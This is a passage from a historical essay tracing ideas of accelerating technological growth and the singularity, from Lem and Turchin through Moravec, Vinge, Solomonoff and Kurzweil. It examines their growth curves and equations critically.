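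The dinner comparison is weaker for pollution. A man who overeats feels the effects himself, but a factory owner can profit from production that makes other people ill and may see no reason to stop. A poor country also does not stop growing just because rich ones have had enough. McCarthy believed that existing science and technology could supply enough energy for the whole world, though he gave no calculation.

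McCarthy made one forecast, that energy use would level off at less than three times what the average American then used, unless people found major new uses for it. American energy use per person peaked later in the 1970s and has since fallen. The memo does not mention intelligent machines, and McCarthy treated technology as a way of meeting human wants, not as something that might grow by improving itself.

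## Lem and Turchin on the evolution of control

Unlike McCarthy, two writers in the Soviet bloc saw technology as a continuation of evolution, in which new kinds of intelligence might take over when old ones reached their limits. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, best known for *Solaris*, expected a shortage of scientists and asked whether machines could replace them. The Soviet physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin thought that life had advanced from the first reflexes to modern science by adding one level of control after another. Both used the terms of cybernetics, which their governments had condemned only a few years earlier.

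### From "pseudoscience" to official science

In 1954 a Soviet dictionary of philosophy still defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" that turned workers into extensions of machines. Peters (2012) argues in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* that the campaign against cybernetics was mostly anti-American and had little to do with the field itself.

The revival began in 1952, when the military engineer Anatoliy Kitov found a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics* in a secret library and decided it was serious science. He wrote a defence of it with the mathematicians Aleksei Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev. Party officials told Kitov and Lyapunov to build support through public lectures before publishing it, and in 1955 the article appeared in a philosophy journal that had published attacks on cybernetics. It helped that Sobolev had worked on the Soviet atomic bomb. By the early 1960s, Peters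 writes, Soviet scientists and officials were promoting cybernetics as a science for building communism.

According to Majewski's *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018), Poland changed course on cybernetics in 1956. Translations followed from 1957, and a Polish Society of Cybernetics opened in 1962 with the economist Oskar Lange as its chairman. Lem had taken up the subject earlier. He taught himself English by reading Wiener with a dictionary, and around 1951 he tried to smuggle cybernetics into a novel under the name "mechaneuristics", but the people deciding whether to publish the book saw that it was cybernetics. Majewski places Lem outside the Polish movement, whose members he never cited.

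### Running out of scientists

Price had argued that science must level off because there cannot be more scientists than people. Lem (1964), in *Summa Technologiae*, cited an earlier book by Price and asked what a civilization could do when its science leveled off.

Lem described science as a channel that carries information from the world to society. The channel has a limited capacity, which society increases by adding scientists, much as an engineer connects more cables in parallel. The additional scientists find more to investigate, which requires still more scientists. This positive feedback stops when there is nobody left to recruit. Lem called this the "megabit bomb" (the 2013 English translation has "megabyte").

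His figures are rough. He counted about 100,000 scientific journals, doubling every fifteen years, and expected a million by 2000. At that rate there would have been only about 530,000. To reach a million, the number would have had to double every eleven years.

Lem also wrote that the number of scientists doubled every ten years but the number of discoveries only every thirty, which matters more to his argument. Over thirty years, the number of scientists grows eightfold while discoveries double, so discoveries per scientist fall to a quarter of their earlier level. In Good's intelligence explosion, by contrast, each improvement makes the next one easier.

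Lem argued against dropping the less promising research because nobody knows in advance which research will succeed. He compared science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes. A group that buys every ticket wins every prize, but one that buys half might win nothing. This is wrong if the tickets are drawn at random, because half of them would almost certainly include between 450 and 550 prizes. The comparison works better if the prizes lie close together, because a society that cuts research gives up whole fields, and one of those fields might have held most of the discoveries it needed.

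Missing a discovery could be fatal if a new source of energy depended on it. Lem argued that if coal and oil had run out around 1900, people would probably never have developed nuclear power, because the research took a great deal of energy. The Meadows team later built a similar race between technology and shortages into their model.

Lem expected the growth of science to slow within thirty to seventy years, between about 1994 and 2034. The number of scientists has stopped doubling every ten years; at that rate, there would now be about seventy times as many as in 1964. But well under one per cent of people are scientists, so a shortage of people can't be the reason. Money probably ran short first, as Platt's figures for research spending had suggested.

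### A win, a draw or a defeat

Lem treated the crisis as a move in a game between civilization and nature. He described three outcomes, and said there could be others.

A win means finding a way to handle any amount of information. Lem thought an army of artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number could not grow for ever either. He considered two more radical solutions. One was to build ever more powerful intelligence amplifiers, which would soon surpass human scientists. The other, which he thought the only route to a complete win, was to "farm" information, getting it from nature without using any brain. His model was heredity. Evolution has accumulated working solutions to problems of flight, vision and chemistry in genes, although no organism worked out the theory.

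In a draw, a civilization with enough energy stops trying to learn everything about nature and encloses itself in an artificial world. Lem called this "encystment". Such a civilization could go on developing, but nobody outside would notice. He thought this was the most likely reason astronomers had found no sign of one.

Lem dismissed the alternative, endless expansion into space. The physicist Freeman Dyson had suggested that advanced civilizations would build a shell around their star, with perhaps a billion times the living space of the Earth. Lem replied that this would only delay the need to limit births. The arithmetic supports him, since a billionfold increase takes only about thirty doublings. At the growth rate of the 1960s, when the world's population was on course to double every 35 years, the shell would be full in about a thousand years.

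In a defeat, a civilization that can't study everything concentrates on a few subjects and neglects the rest. Lem compared the result to the huge jaws and armour of extinct reptiles, which served one purpose well but left the animals helpless in other ways. Each choice of subjects makes later choices harder to reverse, and the state may have to restrict births or decide who enters which profession. Lem expected centuries of gains and setbacks, but not necessarily collapse.

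Unlike von Foerster, who forecast a date, Lem dated only the slowdown, and he allowed forty years between the earliest and latest dates. He gave no dates for the amplifier or the information farm, because either would depend on what people chose to build and whether they succeeded. No curve in the book reaches infinity. Lem.pl's *Summa Technologiae* quotes Lem's later description of the book's contents as "not necessarily prophecies".

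### Building something cleverer than its builder

Lem took the idea of an intelligence amplifier from Ashby but proposed an IQ of 10,000 instead of a million, by analogy with an ordinary machine that might make a worker a hundred times stronger.

Lem argued that an engineer could build a machine cleverer than its builder. An engineer who writes a complete program for a machine also sets the limits of its intelligence, but Lem thought this only seemed to create a paradox, because an engineer doesn't need to understand how a machine works to build it. Similarly, someone who jumps over a ditch doesn't first calculate the forces on each muscle. The brain performs something equivalent to the calculation, but the jumper could not write it down.

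The amplifier could similarly be a "black box", a device that reliably turns certain inputs into certain outputs by a process that nobody can describe. For example, Lem cited an experiment with a colony of ciliates, which are swimming single-celled organisms. The experimenter added powdered iron to their water, and once they had swallowed some with their food, a magnet outside the tank influenced how they moved. This made a controllable system out of parts that no engineer could have designed. Lem admitted that such trials had led to no breakthrough. Steering ciliates is also very far from answering scientific questions.

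The argument shows that people can make things they don't understand. It doesn't show how they would recognise a machine with an IQ of 10,000 or check its answers. Lem said that only the results mattered, but a scientific theory is a result that people can use safely only if they can test it.

Good published his paper on the intelligence explosion a year after *Summa Technologiae*. In his argument, machines cause the acceleration by designing their own successors, whereas in Lem's, people build the machines to sustain growth that is already slowing down. Lem also noted that some law of nature, comparable to the limit on the speed of light, might prevent anyone from improving the amplifiers beyond a certain point.

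Good and Lem also disagreed about the danger. Good listed extermination among the possible outcomes, whereas Lem dismissed a revolt of the machines as a medieval myth about demons retold in technical terms. Lem did expect problems that nobody could yet imagine, and his chapter goes on to discuss the dangers of letting machines make a society's decisions. But *Summa Technologiae* is weak evidence of influence on later writers in English, because most of them could not have read the whole book before the 2013 translation.

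### The metasystem transition

Turchin, born in 1931, worked in nuclear research near Moscow before moving into computing, where he created the programming language Refal. He wrote his book on evolution around 1970. A leading Soviet publisher accepted it but then dropped it because of his political activities. He had called for democratic reform and defended the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, and he later led the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International. The book came out in New York instead.

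In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Turchin defined a metasystem transition as the step from a system to a "metasystem", which contains and controls multiple systems of the original kind. This happens, for example, when a group of cells becomes a single organism that coordinates them.

Principia Cybernetica Web sets out the sequence from animal movement to human society. The last column gives simple examples of each step.

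| New ability | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Position | An animal swims to another place |
| Simple reflex | Movement | It pulls back when something touches it |
| Complex reflex | Simple reflexes | It combines several signals before it reacts |
| Associating | Complex reflexes | A dog learns to salivate at the sound of a bell |
| Thinking | Associating | A person connects two things never seen together |
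| Culture | Thinking | A shared language shapes how people reason |

At each step, something that the environment previously determined becomes open to trial and error. Turchin used a dog to illustrate the step to thinking. A dog can learn to drag a bench to a fence and use it to jump over. An untrained dog will jump if somebody else puts the bench in place, and it knows that benches can move, but it doesn't put the two facts together. A person without a hammer may drive in a nail with a bronze bust of Napoleon, though nothing in that person's experience has linked busts with nails.

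He also gave a more abstract version. Suppose an animal in situation A wants to reach Z. It knows that A can lead to B, C or D, that D can lead to G, H, I or J, and that I can lead to B, C or Z. No single item of this knowledge connects A with Z, and the animal cannot combine the items, so it is stuck or tries things at random. A human with the same knowledge can run through the possibilities in imagination, discard the dead ends and find the route A, D, I, Z.

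Turchin presented this account of thinking as a hypothesis. It may separate people from animals too sharply, and he conceded that apes, which stack boxes to reach food, show the beginnings of imagination.

### Why control leads to growth

The link with acceleration is a rule that Turchin called the "branching of the penultimate level". Once a new level of control appears, the parts just beneath it multiply. Principia Cybernetica Web gives several examples. After life began coding proteins in sequences of nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, the sequences grew to many thousands of units. After cells began to cooperate, organisms with more and more cells appeared. Turchin explained the large human brain in the same way. Once humans could control associating, storing more associations became worthwhile, so the parts of the brain that form them multiplied.

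A workshop illustrates the reason. Ten more workers are of little use if nobody tells them what to do, and they may get in one another's way. With a competent manager, each of them adds to the output, so it pays to hire. The example also suggests why the growth would stop, because one manager can direct only so many people. After that the workshop needs another level of management. On this reading, each level would grow along something like an S-curve, and a series of transitions would form an envelope over these curves.

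The rule predicts that the parts will multiply but not how fast, so it is consistent with either an exponential or a hyperbolic envelope.

In *From Step to Step*, a chapter of the same book, Turchin came closer to explaining why the transitions might keep coming. He pictured a small child at the bottom of a giant staircase. It takes the child years to become able to climb the first step, but after that it can climb them all. Toolmaking has this property, because anyone who can make a tool to work on an object can also treat the tool as an object and make a second tool to improve it. Modern industry, with its machines for making machines, is the result. This "stairway effect" resembles Good's sequence of machines, except that humans do the designing at every step.

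Turchin's dates for these steps seem to show a clear acceleration. The table uses midpoints where he gave only a century or a millennium. It has two columns of intervals because he dated the age of metal from both bronze and iron.

| Step | Turchin's date | Years since the previous step, using bronze | Using iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone hand axes | 700,000 years ago | – | – |
| Tools made of several parts | 40,000 years ago | 660,000 | 660,000 |
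| Farming and herding | 7,000 years ago | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| Metal | 4th millennium BC (bronze) or 1300 BC (iron) | 1,500 | 3,700 |
| Engines | 18th century | 5,250 | 3,050 |
| Automatic control by computers | Mid-20th century | 200 | 200 |

The intervals shrink every time with iron, but with bronze the wait for engines is more than three times as long as the wait for metal. Turchin had reasons for preferring iron as the decisive case, but the example shows how much a pattern of acceleration can depend on which events a writer selects. The pattern also depends on archaeological dates. If farming began more than 11,000 years ago, as archaeologists now think, the two disputed intervals in the bronze column become about equal.

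Turchin called the metasystem transition the "universal quantum of development" and assumed that every qualitative change comes from one somewhere in the system. On that assumption, a historian can always select a transition after the event to explain a change. This is a problem for the whole theory, which would be easier to test if it specified in advance what doesn't count as a transition. Loren Graham, a historian of science at Columbia University, raised a related doubt in the foreword, writing that critics would ask whether readers could clearly understand Turchin's central terms.

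Turchin placed science at the top of his hierarchy and described humanity as a "super-being", with science as its continually improving brain. He warned that a crude version of this idea could justify a totalitarian state. In his theory, the intelligence above the individual is a society of people, and no machine has to be more intelligent than they are.

### Principia Cybernetica and the singularity

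Turchin's theory reached singularity writing through a small group of followers. The American systems scientist Joslyn (1986) reviewed Turchin's book *The Phenomenon of Science* together with his political work. In 1989 the two men founded the Principia Cybernetica Project, which aimed to build a complete philosophy on cybernetic ideas. They set out its principles in their "Cybernetic Manifesto", where they also extended the idea of the super-being, foreseeing that individual people would be physically integrated into "human super-beings".

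Francis Heylighen joined the project in 1990. Its website, Principia Cybernetica Web, later presented all of evolution as a series of metasystem transitions and extended the series into the future. The site's section on the future of humanity includes *The Socio-technological Singularity*, which Heylighen wrote in January 1997 and revised in February 2002.

Heylighen began with population. If N is the population, a plot of 1/N for past years forms a falling line that reaches zero around 2035, nine years later than in the doomsday equation. He knew that growth was already slowing, but he called the slowdown a revolutionary event because it broke a trend as old as humanity. He also wrote that scientific knowledge doubles about every fifteen years and that better communication keeps shortening that period, so knowledge might be growing hyperbolically too. He added Vinge's argument that people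 working with computers would soon reach superhuman intelligence.

In a few paragraphs, Heylighen's page combines three ideas: a quantity that becomes infinite in an equation, a limit to prediction, and the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He connects them by defining a singularity as the point where mathematical modelling breaks down. But a superhuman machine could appear while every modelled quantity was still finite.

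Heylighen's next example came from Peter Peeters, who had plotted how long people took to put about a dozen major discoveries to practical use. The delays shrank along a straight line that reached zero in 2000. Heylighen pointed out that Peeters had few data points and that using inventions at once would not make progress infinite. Progress would become infinite only if each discovery had to wait for people to apply the one before, because infinitely many ever shorter delays would then fit in before 2000. After that year, the line would give negative delays, meaning that people applied discoveries before making them.

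Peeters also applied this "zero point method" to other trends, taking the date when a line reaches zero as a sign of a coming crisis. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, the method "predicted" the First World War and the recessions of 1930 and 1974, but not the Second World War. Heylighen was right to put "predicted" in quotation marks, since all these events were in the past. He also admitted that different variables and periods give different dates, or none, so someone who knows the date of a crisis can probably find a line that leads to it.

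Jacques Vallee, Meyer's co-author in 1975, had a different idea. He extrapolated the growth of computer networks to a time when all existing information would be available instantly everywhere, which he called the "information singularity". Despite its name, this is closer to a plateau, because access could not improve any further. Platt had said much the same about communication in 1965.

Heylighen warned readers not to take such models too literally, calling them metaphors meant to stimulate thought. He saw little sense in arguing over whether the singularity would come in 2029 or 2035, but he thought a fundamental transition was likely in the first half of the 21st century.

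The page includes Vinge's idea and a hyperbolic population curve in a theory that came from Soviet cybernetics, which is good evidence that the two traditions had been connected by 1997. It is not evidence that Vinge had learned anything from Turchin, because Vinge had already made the idea well known when Heylighen added it.

Heylighen expected the transition because he thought information, intelligence and innovation do not face the "limits to growth" that apply to material resources. Lem had argued in 1964 that information does have a limit, because somebody has to discover it. Machines might discover it, but they need materials and energy, and Lem doubted that even artificial scientists could keep multiplying for ever.

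## From the curves to Vinge, Moravec, Solomonoff and Kurzweil

When Heylighen put a hyperbolic population curve and Vinge's argument on one web page in 1997, he joined two bodies of work that had had little connection. Vinge did use a trend curve, but it was a curve of computer hardware that he took from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later drew on both Vinge and Moravec. These writers' source lists show whom they had read, or at least whom they chose to credit. A missing name is weaker evidence than a listed one, because people also pick up ideas from talks and magazines and forget the source.

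### Moravec's missing factor of a million

Moravec began with a practical frustration as a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s. He was programming a vehicle to steer round obstacles with a television camera, and the computer needed several minutes to process each picture. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that AI lacked theory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy's joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

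In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that the computers of the time were about a million times too slow. He repeated the argument for a wider audience in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), which the science fiction magazine *Analog* published in 1979.

Moravec reached the figure in two ways. In the first, based on vision, he assumed that the eye delivers ten pictures a second and that the brain applies a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each one. The laboratory's PDP-10 computer took 160 seconds to perform one such operation on a picture of a million points, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. In the second, he treated each of the brain's 40 billion neurons as a switch that can change a thousand times a second, which gives the brain a capacity of 40 trillion bits a second. He put the PDP-10's capacity at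 8.5 million bits a second. The ratio is nearly five million, though Moravec called it about a million.

Moravec then plotted the price of a transistor, which had fallen from $100 in the early 1950s to a twentieth of a cent in 1976, or roughly tenfold every five years. A small computer nearly as powerful as the PDP-10 cost $1,000, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them, but matching a brain would take a million computers. He expected the price to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as manufacturers put cheap processors into stoves and washing machines, and tenfold in the five years after that. A million dollars would then buy the million computers by 1986, after ten years instead of the fifteen needed at the earlier rate.

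Because the trend is exponential, the date moves by only five years if the brain is ten times more powerful than Moravec thought. But the curve doesn't show that a machine with enough power will think, and McCarthy challenged Moravec on this point in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that current ideas would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power. He also proposed a test. On Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could do all the brain's work on one picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed were all that was missing, he should have had a program that saw correctly but slowly.

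Moravec partly answers this in his second essay by arguing that someone who waits hours for each test result can't try many ideas. That is a good reason to want faster computers. They would help researchers find the right program, but the argument doesn't establish when that would happen. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include the millionfold increase.

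Moravec expected the next stage to resemble Good's intelligence explosion. Intelligent machines would work as programmers and engineers on their own hardware and software, and each generation would be smarter and cheaper than the last. He also described human culture as self-reinforcing, because better communication and larger populations allow more experiments. Taagepera put this feedback loop into equations in the same year.

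Yet the references in the *Analog* article do not include Good, von Foerster or Price. Most are to articles on animals and electronics, many of them from *Scientific American*. The closest to the forecasting tradition is a 1974 RAND Corporation book about the computers of the 1980s. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) suggested that people might amplify their minds as machines had amplified their muscles. Ashby had made the same comparison in 1956, but Moravec mentioned von Neumann and Turing instead. He could have thought of the self-improvement loop on his own, since it follows quickly from expecting machines to do engineers' work.

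His forecasts changed over the years, as he described in 2004:

| When he made it | Calculations per second to match a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of Apollo, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | The same | A supercomputer, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
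| *Robot* (1998) | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The predicted dates get later partly because the forecasts are for different machines. If prices fall a hundredfold per decade, going from about $3 billion to $1,000 takes about 32 years, and a hundredfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power adds another ten. Together these account for 42 of the 46 years between the first date and the last. But the 1976 article was bolder than Moravec's later account suggests. It predicted that a million dollars could buy human equivalence by 1986. Starting from that forecast, the same calculation accounts for only 25 of the 44 years to the last date.

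*Mind Children* made the computing curve well known. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, Moravec expected machines to match humans in perception and movement as well as reasoning within forty years. Ten years later, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) reported that the curve was bending upward, with the computing power a given sum could buy doubling every two years until the 1970s, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s.

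He called this faster than exponential, which need not mean hyperbolic. The caption to his chart, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), gives a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, so the average doubling time was four years in the first period and two in the second. It didn't fall to one year until the late 1990s. If each average is dated to the middle of its period, the doubling time took about forty years to halve and slightly less to halve again. On a hyperbola, the second halving would have taken only half as long as the first. Three rough averages can't establish which curve is right, but they look more like a double exponential, which doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

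### Vinge's singularity

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in its present sense on a panel at the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, as he told Blaschke in a 2003 interview. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." In the passage reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compares the transition that follows to the centre of a black hole, which nobody outside can see into, because superhuman intelligence limits what can be predicted. The passage contains no growth curve and gives no date more specific than "soon".

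Vinge had already written fiction on the theme. "Bookworm, Run!", the first story he sold in the United States, is about a chimpanzee whom researchers raise to human intelligence. *Analog* published it in 1966, five years after Stine's article on vertical trend curves appeared there. Vinge may well have read the article, but he doesn't list it among the sources for his best-known essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity", which he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. The only work by Stine on the list is a 1980 article on getting along with extraterrestrials. The "Platt" on the list is Charles Platt, who had reminded Vinge that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, not the John Platt who wrote about plateaus.

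The argument in the 1993 essay, also available as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge 1993), is short:

1. Superhuman intelligence could come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from close links between people and computers, or from biology.
2. The first three depend largely on hardware, which has improved very steadily.
3. So it will probably arrive within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.
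4. Greater intelligence will speed up progress, including progress in creating still greater intelligence.
5. Old models of the world then fail, and nobody on this side of the change can foresee what follows.

The second step rests on Moravec, since Vinge cites *Mind Children* in his note on the hardware trend. The date range also seems to come largely from Moravec. Vinge reports that most participants in a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years until hardware matched the brain, which gives 2002 to 2032. A minority thought single neurons might compute so much that existing machines fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that if they were right, the singularity might never happen.

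The third step also needs software, which Vinge expected to be hard to write. He thought self-aware machines would probably need computers substantially more powerful than the brain, because programmers would make many false starts. He didn't estimate how long the software would take, so the range of dates accounts for uncertainty about the hardware curve better than uncertainty about the software.

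Vinge credited Ulam and Good. He quoted Ulam's line about an "essential singularity", but added that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, whereas "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He also quoted Good's argument at length and said it captured the essence of the runaway.

It is less clear that either man gave Vinge the idea. In a 2001 interview with *Locus*, he said that in the essay he "also tried to look at precursors", and he told Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's paper. Both remarks suggest that he found these precursors after working out his own view. But in a note to the 1993 essay, he clearly remembered hearing in the 1960s about Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which is to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. So he knew some of Good's ideas early, though not necessarily the intelligence explosion. He believed that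 people who think about technical progress run into the singularity "for the most part independently".

Other parts of Vinge's essay resemble earlier work that he did not list. He devoted a long section to "intelligence amplification", Ashby's phrase, and in a later talk he said that the earliest story he knew about amplifying intelligence by linking brains to computers was one by Poul Anderson from 1962. He compared the approach to the singularity with a shock wave in a fast-moving gas, as John Platt had done in 1965. He also explained human superiority over animals by the ability to try out possibilities in the mind, which is very close to Turchin's account of thinking. Any of these resemblances could be a coincidence, since the shock wave is a natural image for someone trained in mathematics and "intelligence amplification" was in general use by then.

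Vinge's essay has one documented link to the 1960s literature on limits. Vinge wrote that if machines never reach human intelligence, hardware curves will flatten because people can't automate the design work, and progress will end in a comfortable golden age. He took this from *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent. Stent himself had said that transhuman intelligence would upset his forecast.

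In a September 2005 talk, Vinge (2005) also described growth curves in general terms. He presented hardware progress as lying on top of the curves of individual technologies, which is an envelope curve, though he did not use the term. He said he used the word "singularity" by analogy with mathematics, where it can mean a place where some regularity is lost, not "necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". His references include a 2001 paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette on finite-time singularities in world population and economic data, with a note that they had come upon strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction". He evidently knew the hyperbolic tradition by then but did not count it as his own.

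The talk also described a simple way the runaway could fail. If software capability grows only as the logarithm of hardware capability, ten doublings make the hardware about a thousand times more powerful but raise the software by only ten equal steps. Exponential progress in hardware then produces only linear progress in software, and the machines never become good enough to take over their own design.

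### Solomonoff's infinity point

Vinge gave no equation for his runaway, but Ray Solomonoff had published one in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Solomonoff was an American researcher best known for a mathematical theory of learning from data, and he had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. In the paper, he imagined a time when machines equal to human scientists exist and their owners can buy more of them.

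Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on new machines. If R is 1 and prices stay fixed, a year's spending buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff wrote two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first means the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. The second means the price of computing falls faster as the community grows. In 1985, the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or 0.173 a year.

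To combine them, take the rate of change of the first equation. Since R is fixed, d²c/dt² = R × dx/dt. The second equation gives dx/dt = Acx, and Rx is just dc/dt, so

d²c/dt² = Ac × dc/dt

The right-hand side is the rate of change of Ac²/2. Therefore dc/dt equals Ac²/2 plus a constant, and the constant must make dc/dt equal R when c = 1:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

With any positive spending, c rises above 1. The c² term then dominates, and growth follows the simple hyperbola of the doomsday equation, with researchers in place of people. Solomonoff called the date when c becomes infinite the "infinity point". He put it at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Integrating his equation gives slightly less, about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold delays the infinity point by only about seventeen years, because most of the growth comes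 from cheaper computing rather than the budget.

For R = 0.1 the growth goes like this:

| Size of the community | Years since the start | Years for the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 10.9 | – |
| Infinite | 11.0 | – |

Solomonoff cautioned that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He identified the weak point as the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling. That fall had relied on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He admitted that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Ayres had defended envelope curves on the same grounds, but with more confidence.

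He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. But his equation reaches a factor of 100 only six weeks before it goes to infinity, when computing power per dollar is doubling every fifteen days. No factory could redesign and build its products that fast. Growth could continue more slowly after the equations failed, but the eleven-year figure would then no longer follow from them.

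To estimate the starting date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1 and an infinity point around 2036. The calculation assumes that the programs exist by then. Solomonoff thought a general theory of problem solving might take anywhere from one to fifty years.

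The paper cites only a few works, by the artificial intelligence researchers Douglas Lenat, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, some of their co-authors, and Solomonoff himself. It does not cite Good, Ulam or anyone who fitted population curves. Solomonoff used Toffler's phrase "future shock" for the effect of receiving a century of inventions in a single year, but by 1985 this was an everyday expression. Vinge's 1993 reference list does not include Solomonoff. The closest match between the doomsday equation and the intelligence explosion therefore seems to have arisen independently of both, and to have had little early influence on Vinge, the best-known writer on the subject.

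### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, who had built reading machines for the blind and early speech recognition systems, presented his "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He argued that an evolving process speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to make the next. According to Maisonneuve (2010), the book included the curves but not the Singularity, which Kurzweil took up in the following years, beginning with debates with Vinge. The word was central to his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" and appeared in the title of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

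Kurzweil's main evidence was the growth of computing since 1900, which he explained with stacked S-curves. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits each improved and then stalled, and the next technology took over. Forecasters had drawn such envelope curves in the 1960s, but the resemblance doesn't show that Kurzweil got the idea from them. He did draw on Moravec, whose list of computers and *Mind Children* are among the data sources for his chart in *Exponential Growth of Computing*. In the 2005 book he also quoted Ulam's line, Good and Vinge, so his account of the idea's origins shares much with Vinge's.

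The 2001 essay includes a small model of the growth. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. In slightly different letters from his:

- Knowledge makes computers better: V = aW.
- Better computers add to knowledge faster: dW/dt = bV.

Together these give dW/dt = abW, an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil then let spending on computers grow by a steady percentage g as well, which multiplies the right-hand side by exp(gt). The solution is a double exponential:

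W = W₀ exp{(ab/g)[exp(gt) − 1]}

Neither version has a singularity, because exp(gt) is finite at every date and so is its exponential. Kurzweil's model differs from Solomonoff's equation in what drives the acceleration. In Kurzweil's model, spending rises over time regardless of what computers have achieved. If spending rose in proportion to W instead, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and W would reach infinity at a finite date.

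Kurzweil fitted twentieth-century computers with a formula of the double-exponential kind. The calculations per second that $1,000 buys are 10 to the power

6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 |
| 1950 | 1.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion |
| 2023 | About 10¹⁶ |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2100 | 2 × 10⁵⁸ |

Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. His curve never becomes infinite, but it eventually exceeds physical limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, so by 2100 Kurzweil's $1,000 would have to buy over 40,000 tonnes of computer working at that limit. Computing has grown enormously, but not along a double exponential. A good graphics card of 2025 performed about 5 × 10¹³ standard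 calculations a second per $1,000, roughly a thousandth of what Kurzweil's formula gives for that year. The less precise arithmetic that AI programs use closes part of the gap.

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that growth would remain finite in strict mathematical terms but become so rapid that it would seem to tear the fabric of history. He dated the Singularity to 2045 by comparing the power of machines with that of all human brains, and a different ratio would give a different year on the same curve. Readers still confuse this finite growth with a mathematical singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains the name as the point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and then identifies the function as Kurzweil's exponential trend, which never reaches infinity.

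### The quarrel over milestones

Another of Kurzweil's charts shows the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer. For each milestone he plotted the time until the next one against the time before the present, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, but critics complained that he had picked the events to fit it.

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, had meanwhile gathered thirteen lists of milestones from different sources. He published his analysis in 2002 in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the journal that had printed Meyer and Vallee's hyperbolas. He grouped the events into 28 turning points and tried an exponential and a logistic curve. He preferred the logistic, which implied that the pace of change had already peaked and would decline.

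Kurzweil answered the charge of hand-picking milestones by plotting fifteen lists in *The Singularity Is Near*, most of them from Modis's collection. Their sources included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the lists showed much the same trend. Modis was not persuaded. Selecting milestones takes judgement, and Modis's own method also assumed that they were equally important. In a 2006 review, "The Singularity Myth", he accused Kurzweil of mistaking the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil's model of stacked S-curves already allowed for this, but only as long as new curves keep replacing the old ones.

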